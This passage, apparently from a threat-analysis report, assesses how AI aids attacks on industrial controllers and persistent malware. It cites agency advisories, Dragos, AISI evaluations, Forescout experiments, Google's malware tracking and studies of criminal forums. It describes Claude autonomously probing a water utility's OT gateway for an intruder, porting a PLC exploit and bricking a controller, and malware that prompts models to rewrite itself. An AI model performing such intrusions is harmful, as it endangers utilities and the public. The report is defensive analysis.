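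The agencies think the attackers are probably testing their methods on particular controller models and studying their targets so that they can cause disruption later. Writing to a controller is more serious than reading from it because a changed value can change what a machine does. The agencies say the writing they saw may have been for gathering information, testing, or pre-positioning.

The agencies named no attacker and reported no damage or interruption at any plant. They also didn't say how many controllers were involved or how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They said AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such tools, but offered no measurement. Intelligence agencies often have evidence that they can't publish, so the claim deserves some weight, but outsiders can't use it to estimate how much AI helps attackers.

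Siemens described the threat more calmly than the agencies did. A spokesperson told reporters that the company had "not identified increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities", according to TechCentral.ie. Siemens said the hackers were using new techniques against possible configuration mistakes that it had already described in July. In its security bulletin, Siemens calls the activity a "potential" active threat, while the agencies say the risk is not "theoretical". According to the bulletin, the official warnings escalated during 2026. US agencies flagged S7 controllers as possible targets in April, named one model in late July, and devoted an advisory to the series in August.

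The two accounts are compatible. Customers may notice little of quiet scanning and test connections, and a manufacturer presumably hears mostly about the attacks that customers notice. Siemens and the agencies also have different incentives, since Siemens has equipment to sell and the agencies would rather warn too early than too late. AI helped the attackers, but both accounts agree on the most important technical point, that the weaknesses being exploited were already publicly known.

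Greig suggests that the advisory extends the water campaign to other industries. If so, AI may also have played a part in the water attacks. But the agencies didn't connect the scripts to the incidents in Minnesota or any other state, and Forescout offers no evidence that AI was used in them. Until such evidence appears, it would be a mistake to count the water attacks as AI-enabled.

### From the office network towards the plant

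Controllers that are not on the internet are partly protected because attackers must first get through the office network. Most criminals who break into an office network want data or money, and many would not recognise a route to the plant. An intrusion at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, suggests that AI can point out such a route to them.

In February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from an unknown attacker who had spent two months breaking into Mexican government organisations and stealing records with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the files that concerned the water utility. In *AI in the Breach*, Dragos describes what it found in more than 350 artefacts, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

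The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office. Although nobody had told it anything about industrial systems or asked it to look for them, it recognised the server as a gateway to operational technology, rated it a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected the login page. It read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever got into the industrial systems.

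Claude also did most of the technical work in the office network. It wrote a 17,000-line program to explore the network and steal data, and kept improving it as parts of it failed. The GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours, and that Claude found the gateway within hours of gaining access, considerably sooner than a person working by hand normally would. These estimates rest on expert judgment, since nobody ran the same intrusion without AI.

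Dragos concludes that current models add no new capability specific to industrial systems. The methods were all publicly known, and an industrial engineer would have recognised the gateway immediately. AI made the plant more visible to an attacker who had shown no interest in it. Dragos also says it has not seen AI autonomously compromising and disrupting infrastructure in a real attack, and that some of the public discussion has been hype. This judgement is more credible because Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and has little to gain from playing down the threat, though its advice that plants need more monitoring does match what it sells.

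Even so, the case matters because AI could increase the number of attempts. Thousands of criminals break into office networks every year for reasons unrelated to industrial equipment, and the plant's main protection from them has been that they didn't know it was there. If their AI tools routinely identify the route to the plant, some will try it, out of curiosity or because a water company might pay a large ransom.

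The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how far a model can get along this route by itself. Its cyber range "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts with network access and must get through ordinary office systems before it reaches the industrial part.

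In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office part, so its failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then failed for the same reason. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That version also completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network.

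Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. But the three complete runs show that a model can carry out the industrial steps of a simulated attack without human help, and they came within weeks of the first failure. The stronger models of late 2026 would probably do better.

The simulation is easier to attack than a real plant. AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended, with nobody watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. At Monterrey, one adequate password stopped the attack. A real plant also has staff who can notice an overflowing tank and turn a valve by hand.

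### Taking over the controller itself

An attacker who can run their own program on a controller has far more control over it, including how it interacts with other equipment, than one limited to its normal functions. In earlier research, Forescout used this kind of access to show how an attacker could override the safety system of a movable bridge. The work took so much expertise that the company told most plant owners to treat such attacks as a low priority.

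Forescout's researchers have since tested whether AI changes that advice. Kovacs (2026) covered the results on 1 September in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. The researchers already had a working exploit, a way to take advantage of a software flaw, for one controller made by the German company WAGO. They asked Claude to adapt it to a similar WAGO model with the same flaw, and gave Claude the old exploit, a copy of the second controller's built-in software, analysis tools and a real controller to test on.

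Claude's first attempt found a different weakness, possibly a new one, which the researchers set aside. A later session produced an exploit that didn't work. After more sessions, in which the researchers steered it away from dead ends, Claude crashed the controller. Making the controller run a chosen program took much longer, because its normal routines kept erasing the program before it could start. Claude spent a long time on wrong explanations and unrelated code. The researchers eventually switched to a stronger version of Claude, told it to ask for help when unsure, and showed it where the flaw was in the software.

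Once Claude understood the problem, it went from a harmless test to two working programs in 12 minutes. Both made the controller send a message over the network. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in fees.

The researchers then asked Claude to build a hidden program that would let an attacker control the device remotely. One of its attempts overwrote part of the controller's permanent memory and destroyed the device.

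Forescout concedes that, without AI, the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply, and left the controller working. For an expert, the uplift on this task may therefore have been zero or negative. The argument about missing knowledge is about novices, but the experiment didn't include one. A novice would have had nobody to point Claude to the flaw.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The fees would fit within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, the lowest on RAND's scale, though the total leaves out the researchers' time and the earlier sessions. It was harder to find a person who could tell when the model was wrong. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were well behind the best models available by the end of 2026. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone had been doubling every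 4.7 months, and its tests include some of the same kind of software analysis. If progress on controllers is similar, the need for an expert could shrink quickly. It may be slower, though, because models can practise more easily on ordinary software, where mistakes do no damage, than on a physical device that they can destroy.

### How far access leads to damage

In all of this evidence, AI helped attackers find, reach or break into industrial equipment. Very little of it shows whether AI can supply knowledge of a particular plant's process. The simulated cooling tower comes closest, but it is a single small system that its designers built to be attackable.

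Some specialists think this remaining step is easy. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that the activity in the Siemens advisory was the first half of an attack, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". The 12 minutes in Forescout's experiment seem to support him, but those programs only sent network messages. Once attackers have taken over a controller, they can easily make it do something, but they still have to know what to make it do.

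Proctor is right if the aim is simply to stop things working. The Minnesota attackers knocked out controllers at more than 30 water systems in a coordinated operation, which would have been very difficult if they had needed to study each town's pipes and pumps first. One script can work on hundreds of controllers of the same model, but the processes those controllers run are all different. AI that writes better scripts therefore increases simple disruption much more than carefully chosen damage.

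An example with invented numbers shows how much the added harm depends on whether AI gives attackers knowledge of industrial processes. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year on exposed controllers. Half of the attempts stop some equipment, at an average cost of $40,000, and one attempt in a thousand causes a disaster costing $100 million. Expected harm is $2 million a year from stoppages and $10 million from disasters, or $12 million in total. Now suppose AI lets less skilled people make another 100 attempts a year. If they can stop equipment but don't understand the processes, they add $2 million. If AI also gives them the original attackers' process knowledge, they add $12 million, which doubles the total.

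AI could plausibly gain that knowledge by reading the drawings and manuals on a plant's office computers. The Monterrey attacker's models were already sorting large amounts of stolen data. A model that could correctly work out from a utility's documents what each setting does, and which safety system would intervene, would remove much of the remaining difficulty. In Monterrey, the model used the manufacturer's documentation only to guess passwords.

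*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected machine learning to help mainly attackers who are already skilled. An attacker could train a model on data from a plant's network and use it to plan an attack with less risk of failure. The model could also generate false sensor readings, so that the plant's controls respond to conditions that don't exist and damage the equipment or the product. The five agencies, by contrast, worry that AI will lower the technical barriers to an attack. Both could be right, because they describe different stages of an attack. Language models help inexperienced attackers get in, while a detailed model of the process is useful mainly to a team that already has access and knows what data to collect. States with such teams have rarely used them for destruction, perhaps for reasons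 that have little to do with skill.

Inexperienced attackers could also do serious damage by accident. Claude destroyed Forescout's controller while trying to follow instructions, and a similar mistake in a working plant could stop a process at a bad moment. An intact safety system makes an accidental disaster unlikely, because it responds to dangerous pressure whether or not an attacker planned it. This is why the agencies' listing of safety controllers as targets is one of the more worrying details in the advisory. Triton's developers also made their mistake in a safety controller, and it happened to shut the plant down.

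Supporters also point out that controllers are slow to replace, which matters even if AI has not yet caused any physical damage. A controller that a water company installs in 2026 may still be running in 2040, while AI's abilities are changing within months. If the company waits for proof that AI can produce a chosen physical effect, it will have to replace or isolate its equipment after attackers have acquired that ability, during outages that it has to plan weeks ahead. A bank, by contrast, can change its payment checks in days to counter fraud. This is a good reason to start work on controllers early, even for someone who expects fraud to cause larger losses for the next few years.

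## The case for putting persistent malware first

A spy copying engine designs, a gang preparing to extort a hospital and a state planning to cut a city's power all benefit from lasting, undetected access. People who put persistent malware first argue that defenders should focus on this shared need.

An intruder with hidden access can also do a lot of harm before anyone notices. Suppose one copies documents worth $2,000 a day from an engineering firm. If the firm discovers the intruder after ten days, it loses $20,000. If it takes a year, it loses $730,000 and may never connect the loss with the foreign rival that starts underbidding it. Victims can only report thefts they know about, which is another reason to think the FBI's figures for malware losses are too low.

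The case for putting persistent malware first is strongest when attackers want secrets, need time to learn their way around a network, or want to choose when to strike. Some attacks don't need lasting access. The false timber invoice needs no access at all, and the attackers who disabled Minnesota's water controllers seem to have needed only equipment they could reach from the internet.

### How intruders stay and why removal is hard

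An intruder who wants to stay in a system needs a way back in after a restart, a way to send instructions, and enough concealment to avoid attention. Malware can provide all three, but a stolen password provides some of them just as well. An intruder who logs in as a real employee can do so again after any restart, and leaves nothing for a virus scanner to find.

Defenders have to close every route back in, because an intruder can return through any one they miss. Ideally they close them all at about the same time, since an intruder who notices the first repair can set up new routes before the rest are closed. Some of these routes are in routers and other equipment that hardly anyone inspects. Login records may not go back to the start of the intrusion, and then defenders can't tell which machines to trust. Often the only safe option is to rebuild the affected systems and replace every password.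 That is expensive in an office, and it could take months in a plant that restarts equipment only during planned outages.

Intruders are harder to remove when they leave behind a variety of malicious programs. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of recognising any one program. If the intruder has left five identical copies, the defenders recognise either all of them or none, so the clean-up succeeds 90% of the time. If the five programs are all different, and recognising one doesn't help with the others, the chance of removing them all is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. With ten different programs it is 35%. Writing ten different programs used to take a lot of skilled work, but supporters of this view think AI is making it easy.

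### Volt Typhoon

The best evidence that states value hidden access for its own sake comes from Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for China. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported that the group had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning itself to cross into operational technology and disrupt services during a crisis or war, since its choice of targets didn't look like ordinary spying. One victim was the public utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts, where the intruders stayed in the network for more than 300 days.

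Volt Typhoon relied largely on stolen accounts and the operating system's built-in administration tools inside its victims' networks. It did use malware on hijacked home and small-office routers to disguise where its connections came from, but even a scanner that recognised all malware would have missed most of what the group did inside the victims' networks. The case therefore strongly supports worrying about persistence but gives little reason to concentrate on malware.

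The campaign is also part of the baseline, since the agencies did not attribute any of it to AI and some of the intrusions began years before ChatGPT appeared. There is also no public evidence that the group has used its access to disrupt anything, so the harm so far consists mainly of the cost of removing that access and the threat of what the group could do with it. The attackers who studied Siemens controllers in 2026 may have had a similar purpose.

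AI could still reduce the labour needed for the next campaign of this kind. An attacker using built-in tools has to know what each tool does on each system and interpret the output, and language models are good at both.

### Four things called "AI malware"

Reports of "AI malware" cover four different things. AI plays a different role in each, and only some have much to do with persistence.

| Kind | What the attacker gains | Main weakness |
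|---|---|---|
| Code written with AI help | Faster development and more versions for the same effort | Somebody must still specify and test it, and the AI company may see the work |
| Code that queries a model while it runs | Instructions that vary from one machine to the next | It must be able to reach a model, and the model may refuse or make mistakes |
| Code that spreads itself | Many victims without extra work for each one | Rapid spread attracts attention |
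| A model used by a live intruder | Help suited to the network the intruder is in | Hurried, automated activity is often easy to notice |

One program can belong to more than one row, and the spreading in the third row doesn't require AI at all.

### Code written with AI help

VoidLink is the most impressive documented example. It is a collection of programs for controlling hacked servers that run Linux, the operating system behind most cloud services. It hides deep in the operating system, adapts to the security products it finds and has features that hinder removal. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the security company's researchers first took it for a large project by an advanced group, then found planning documents and source code that the developer had accidentally left on an open server.

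The documents described more than 30 weeks of work by three teams that an AI model had invented. The developer, probably one person, had asked an AI coding assistant for a detailed plan and then had it build the software one stage at a time. The earliest plan is dated 27 November 2025, and by 4 December the software worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point gave the same documents to a model, which produced code that resembled the original.

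AI probably contributed less than the one-week figure suggests. The developer gave the assistant some existing code to start from, though Check Point thinks there was little of it. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found victims dating back to September 2025, more than two months before the plans. Talos thinks the intruders were using version 1.0, while Check Point's documents describe version 2.0. If so, the developer was rebuilding a working product and already knew what it had to do. Talos still thinks a small team would have struggled to build VoidLink in about two months without AI.

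Intruders used VoidLink on real networks. Cisco Talos traced it to victims in technology and financial services up to January 2026. The intruders got in with passwords they already had or through flaws in server software, and they didn't seem to use AI once inside. Talos described no specific loss to any victim. It also couldn't rule out an authorised security test, because VoidLink records every action and gives supervisors their own accounts, features criminals rarely bother with. AI sped up development for somebody who was already capable. That would be useful to a spy agency with many targets, but it doesn't show that a beginner could have built the same malware.

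Other attackers have used AI to pad their programs. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular review of how hackers use AI, describes two malicious programs that suspected Russian hackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. The other had comments identifying the code that did nothing, so the padding probably didn't slow analysts down much.

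Developers who ask a commercial model for help show their work to the company that runs it. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that an Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

### Code that queries a model while it runs

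Most malicious programs contain the instructions they run, but some malware instead sends an AI model a built-in request in ordinary language and runs whatever the model returns. This leaves defenders with less fixed code to recognise.

The first one that Google saw in a live operation was LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team (CERT-UA) reported that attackers posing as a ministry representative had emailed the program to government bodies. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes how the program collected details of the computer, searched three common folders for documents and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

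AI contributed very little to LameHug. As Google Threat Intelligence Group explains, the program sent fixed requests to an open model (one that anybody can download) hosted by Hugging Face, and ran the answers without checking them. The requests were for routine commands that a competent programmer could have written in minutes. The attackers may have wanted to keep recognisable commands out of the program or to test the method on a live target. Neither Google nor the Ukrainian team said how many documents the attackers stole. LameHug also seems to have been meant to collect documents, not to keep access for months.

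A program that Google calls PROMPTFLUX is much closer to persistent malware. One version prompted Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's entire code. PROMPTFLUX saved the new copy where the computer would start it automatically, and tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders. In theory, a scanner that recognised one version would miss the next. When Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025, it was still in development or testing, and some features were switched off. Google judged that it couldn't yet compromise a victim's device or network, and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

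PROMPTSPY, a malware program for Android phones, uses Google's Gemini model to help it stay on the phone. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back instructions on what to press to keep itself in the list of recent apps. A separate part of the program, which doesn't rely on Gemini, can make the uninstall button unresponsive. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers PROMPTSPY a notable advance on earlier Android malware, which depended heavily on human operators, but it identified no victims and found no infected apps in Google's app store. The model made a real but modest contribution, because it can work out where to press on phones with different layouts without the developer having to write separate instructions for each one.

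In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. Two days later it learned that the program was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. According to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), ESET's researchers replied that this supported their belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and that it was still the first known case of its kind. The NYU researchers had run it only on isolated test systems, so it harmed nobody.

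The experiment is still useful evidence of what models can do. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models on systems set up as a personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller. The program had a model explore the machine, pick out sensitive files, choose an attack, and write the attack code and the ransom note. On average the models identified six or seven of every ten sensitive files, and they did worst on the controller. The larger model always wrote the encryption code correctly, while the smaller one did so in one case out of eight. A full run would have cost about $0.70 at the prices of a leading commercial model.

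No two runs produced the same code, and a persistent intruder would want that variety. But Raz and colleagues assumed the attacker had already got into the machine, and their prototype had no way to persist, gain higher permissions or move to other machines. The prototype is evidence about the last stage of an intrusion, and it does not show whether a model could keep an intruder hidden for a year.

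### Cutting off the model

Malware that relies on an AI model stops working properly if it can't reach one. Google could act quickly against PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSPY because both depended on Gemini. The connection can also reveal the malware. If a clerk's computer contacts an AI service at three in the morning, a security team has reason to investigate, at least until ordinary office software routinely does the same.

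This is a serious drawback for an intruder who wants to stay for years, because every request is another chance to be discovered. A conventional program can wait silently for months without relying on anyone else's service.

Attackers can make their malware less vulnerable to losing access to an AI model. PROMPTSPY's operators could replace its Gemini access keys remotely if Google blocked the old ones. An open model can run on the attacker's own hardware, where no AI company can withdraw it. LameHug ran its open model through Hugging Face's service instead, but Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team is watching its use of an open model closely.

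Other attackers use the victim's own AI tools or services. One program in Google's November 2025 review stole software developers' passwords and access keys, then used AI tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more. In a later case described by SecurityBrief, an intruder got into an organisation's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run unauthorised AI work. Blocking the attacker's own AI accounts would not stop either attack.

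An AI company also cannot always recognise a harmful request. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, an apparent proof of concept that prompts Gemini for code to fetch and start another program. Plenty of legitimate software does that, so the request looks harmless on its own.

### Code that spreads itself

The Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library of software packages that programmers build into their own products. Once it reached a programmer's computer, it searched for passwords and access keys and published what it found on the internet. It then used any stolen publishing keys to insert itself into that programmer's other packages, which exposed everyone who installed them. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages. A larger second wave in November could also delete the user's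 files if it failed to steal or spread.

Shai-Hulud was certainly deployed, and it harmed software developers and the organisations whose keys it exposed. AI's part is much less certain. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks judged with moderate confidence that a language model had written one of the malware's scripts, mainly because of the style of the comments and the emojis in them. Even if they are right, the malware relied on stolen keys and programmers' trust in one another to spread, and criminals were writing self-spreading programs decades before language models existed.

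The criminal group TeamPCP exploited the same kind of trust in early 2026. It tampered with popular software projects, including a security scanner and LiteLLM, which connects companies' software to AI services. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP planted a password stealer in the systems developers use to build their products, took valuable cloud keys, and made money from them through ransomware and extortion gangs. Google's investigators handled many such incidents.

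AI software was the target of this attack, and Google does not say AI helped carry it out, though news coverage could easily label it AI malware. The case supports the concern about persistence in a different way, because a stolen cloud key keeps working after the victim deletes the malicious package. Unless someone also cancels the key, the intruder still has access without any malware.

### Models used by live intruders

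In the fourth kind, a person, or an AI agent acting for one, uses a model during the intrusion, and the malware itself may be ordinary. The attacker at Monterrey's water utility worked this way, and other groups have used agents in espionage and extortion campaigns.

So far, AI agent software seems to make intruders faster but easier to notice. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw several groups, including criminals and suspected Chinese spies, use publicly available agent software in live intrusions. Google said these systems "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traffic and traces of code that help defenders catch them. It expects their stealth and sophistication to improve.

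One operation connects automation with persistence. On an exposed server, Google found AI agents that compared old and patched versions of popular web applications, worked out what each patch had fixed and wrote attacks on sites that hadn't installed it. The server also held scripts for installing hidden back doors on websites and removing those planted by rival attackers. The operator evidently thought access to the sites was worth keeping and defending, at least against other criminals.

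### Whether AI makes access last longer

The documented cases don't yet show that AI helps malware keep its access to a system. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. One was LameHug, another was a password stealer that used victims' AI tools, and the third contained text meant to mislead AI-based security products. None of the three used a model to keep its access. PROMPTFLUX, another of the five, did, but it was experimental. In February 2026, the group still saw no revolutionary change from experimental AI techniques in malware.

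Conventional malware already persists very well, which limits how much AI can add. In the hypothetical plant attack described earlier, perfect persistence would raise the chance of staying in the office network from 80% to 100%, but it would raise the chance of completing the whole attack only from 1% to 1.25%.

Supporters can fairly object that this calculation treats the stages as independent. An intruder who stays for a year has more time to find the controllers and study the process. If the extra time raised the chance of reaching the controllers from 50% to 75%, and the chance of producing the intended effect from 5% to 15%, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.15, or about 5.6%. These numbers are also invented, but the mechanism is plausible, so persistence could matter beyond its direct effect on its own stage.

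A stronger argument is that AI reduces the work needed to vary and maintain malware. Long-term access needs maintenance because operating systems change, defenders learn to recognise old programs and relay machines go offline. Google Threat Intelligence Group has some evidence that attackers use AI for this work. A Chinese espionage group used Gemini to speed up the development of software that was probably meant to manage a network of routers and mobile devices for disguising its connections. Volt Typhoon depended on a similar network. If one person with AI can maintain what previously took a team, a state could keep access to more organisations for the same money.

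Variety may help attackers less than the clean-up calculation implied. Malware that automatically changes its own code has existed since around 1990, and security companies responded by checking what programs do as well as what they look like. Ten programs with different code may all launch when the computer starts, contact an outside server and read files that the user never opens. Defenders who watch for that behaviour could catch all ten. The 35% figure is realistic only if AI also varies the behaviour, and most of the samples so far vary only the code.

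Intruders are being discovered sooner than they once were, which is somewhat reassuring. In cases investigated by Mandiant, a Google company, the median time an intruder went undetected, known as dwell time, fell from 416 days in 2011 to 10 in 2023 and was 11 in 2024. Ransomware accounts for part of the fall, because attackers who use it reveal themselves when they demand payment. In 2024, the median was 5 days when the attacker told the victim and 26 when an outside organisation did.

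A median barely reflects the long intrusions that worry supporters most. If 99 intruders stay for 11 days and one stays for five years, the median is 11 days, but the one long intrusion accounts for 63% of the days intruders spent inside. Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. The 2024 figure predates Google's discovery of malware that queries a model, so it can't show whether such malware has changed how long intruders stay.

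The same blind spot affects the evidence on AI-written malware. Check Point learned how VoidLink was made only because the developer left a server open. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) argues that capable attackers who use AI well leave far fewer traces in the forums that researchers watch. This is a good reason not to assume that the short list of known cases is complete. But the lack of traces doesn't show how many such programs exist, so it can't support a high ranking by itself.

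AI may make lasting access less important for some criminals. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports Google's description of attackers who used AI agents to compromise a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Attackers that quick can finish before a typical company notices them, so they gain little from malware that survives a restart. A state that wants to be able to cut off water during a future war still needs access that lasts for years, however fast it can work.

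## The case that AI has changed little so far

Most of the attacks described so far, including those that used AI-written scripts, relied on weaknesses that a security team would have recognised in 2020. Sceptics think the main lesson is that attackers use AI to save time on methods they already knew, and that most break-ins still succeed because of a weak password, an exposed machine or a missing update.

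Sceptics also think ranking AI threats can do harm. Suppose a water company has $20,000 to spend on security, and its managers have just read that AI is behind most ransomware. They might buy a product that promises to detect AI attacks and leave the default password on a pump controller unchanged.

Picus Security's *Red Report 2025* (2025) described AI-driven attacks as still "more hype than reality". The company examined more than a million malware samples from 2024 and recorded over 14 million malicious actions, 93% of which used ten of the hundreds of techniques in MITRE's catalogue. It also found that theft of passwords and other credentials had tripled.

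The 93% figure is good evidence that attackers stick to familiar methods, but it doesn't show whether people or AI wrote the malware. Picus would count an AI-written password stealer under the same technique as one written by a person. The samples also predate the first malware that Google saw querying an AI model in a live operation, in mid-2025. The next edition covers more than 1.1 million files from 2025. Cyber Magazine's *Picus Red Report 2026 Finds 38% Drop in Ransomware Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop in ransomware to attackers choosing to stay hidden instead. That supports the concern about persistence, but attackers could have made the change without AI.

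*Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that new business models have driven cybercrime more than new technology has, and that criminals innovate when they have to. For example, ransomware gangs made far more money once they began renting their software to other criminals and threatening to publish stolen files, and neither change needed a technical breakthrough. On this view, a gang that earns a good living from stolen passwords has little reason to experiment with AI until defenders make stolen passwords useless.

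### What criminals tell each other

The most thorough evidence that AI has changed little so far comes from criminals' own conversations. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions with AI-related words, all started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these discussions closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 others.

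Most of the useful AI work forum members described was ordinary programming. People who could already code used chatbots to find errors and write routine software, much as they had once used web searches and cheat sheets. Many were talking about their legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little, because they couldn't tell when the AI's code was wrong and could easily get ready-made attack scripts that worked. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to make malware harder to detect. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with AI, another mocked the result as easy work for a security analyst.

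Chatbots sold for crime also disappointed their users. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about how the chatbots would change hacking, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Tricks for getting round the safeguards on mainstream models became harder to find after late 2024 and often stopped working within days. Many members turned to open models on their own computers, where no company could tighten the safeguards, but complained that these were slow and much less capable. The complaint about capability may soon be outdated as open models improve.

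AI made more difference in businesses that already depended on volume. Members used it to fill junk websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots, and produce pictures and messages for romance scams. But operators of junk websites blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors, and some romance scammers thought lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and found that since January forum members had begun using Anthropic's Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were also doing. They still used it mainly for the ordinary software that a criminal business needs, and beginners still complained that getting anything useful from it took expertise. Many members announced finished AI-assisted projects but then couldn't make money from them. Prices for software work fell as more people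 offered it.

This is strong evidence about small-time criminals, but it covers only part of the threat. The researchers deliberately excluded states and organised crime groups, and the forums offered little direct insight into large-scale fraud, where scam compounds already use ChatGPT routinely. Criminals who find a profitable method also have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that the forums reward boasting, and that people would soon be selling and teaching any method that really worked. That reply is persuasive about tools that criminals want to sell, but less so about tools that a spy agency or gang keeps to itself.

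### How anyone knows that AI was used

Both sides in this argument rely on evidence about who used AI, and all of that evidence has gaps.

AI companies can see what customers ask their models to do, which victims cannot, but they learn nothing about criminals who use a competitor's service or run an open model themselves. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted a year of misuse of Anthropic's models by the techniques in MITRE's catalogue. According to the company's summary, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the analysis covered 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only banned accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess. Someone who asked for one script and left would be less likely to qualify than someone who ran a whole intrusion through Claude, so the sample probably exaggerates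 how extensively the typical offender uses AI.

Outsiders generally can't check such data. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend. Critics have also doubted Anthropic's account of an AI-run espionage campaign.

Victims rarely see the attacker's tools, and an investigator who recovers malware has only the finished program and must guess how its author worked.

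Much of the guessing about whether attackers used AI relies on style. *How ChatGPT upended email*, by the email security company Mimecast, lists phrases that it treats as signs of AI in malicious emails. They include "Hello!" and "I hope this message finds you well", which people were writing long before ChatGPT. Style is no more reliable for code, because a person can type the kind of comments and emojis that suggested AI use in the Shai-Hulud worm.

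Automatic classifiers also make mistakes, and these matter most when AI use is rare. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 malicious messages, or 5%. A classifier that catches 90% of the AI-written messages and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones would flag 45 AI-written messages and 95 human-written ones. The total of 140 would put AI's share at 14%, nearly three times the true figure, even though people wrote about two-thirds of the flagged messages.

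Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates:

true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (d − f)

d is the proportion of AI-written messages that the classifier catches, and f is the proportion of human-written messages that it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true 5%. The correction is sensitive to mistakes in f. If the classifier actually flags 12% of human messages and the researchers assume 10%, they will estimate about 7% instead of 5%.

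Emails from before ChatGPT provide a sensible way to measure how often a detector mistakes human writing for AI writing, because people almost certainly wrote them. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago used this method on emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda, the security company that supplied the emails, reported in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) that AI was writing 51% of spam by the end of the period but only 14% of business email compromise messages. The method assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. If they have picked up habits from chatbots, or work from templates that AI once improved, the detector will wrongly flag more of their emails. An increase of a few percentage points in this error rate could noticeably distort the 14% figure, but it couldn't explain most of the rise to 51%.

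The results fit the sceptics' account quite well. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer mistakes but conveyed no more urgency than the others. Barracuda concluded that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails, and perhaps their English, without changing their tactics.

Hughes and colleagues used an open language model to pick out discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking from the 97,895, and it selected 2,603. About a fifth of these had nothing to do with the subject, and the model put nearly all of them in the wrong category. The selection itself was more misleading than these errors, because it made AI-assisted coding look like the main use of AI when the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. Anyone who searches specifically for AI-written malware risks overstating its importance in the same way.

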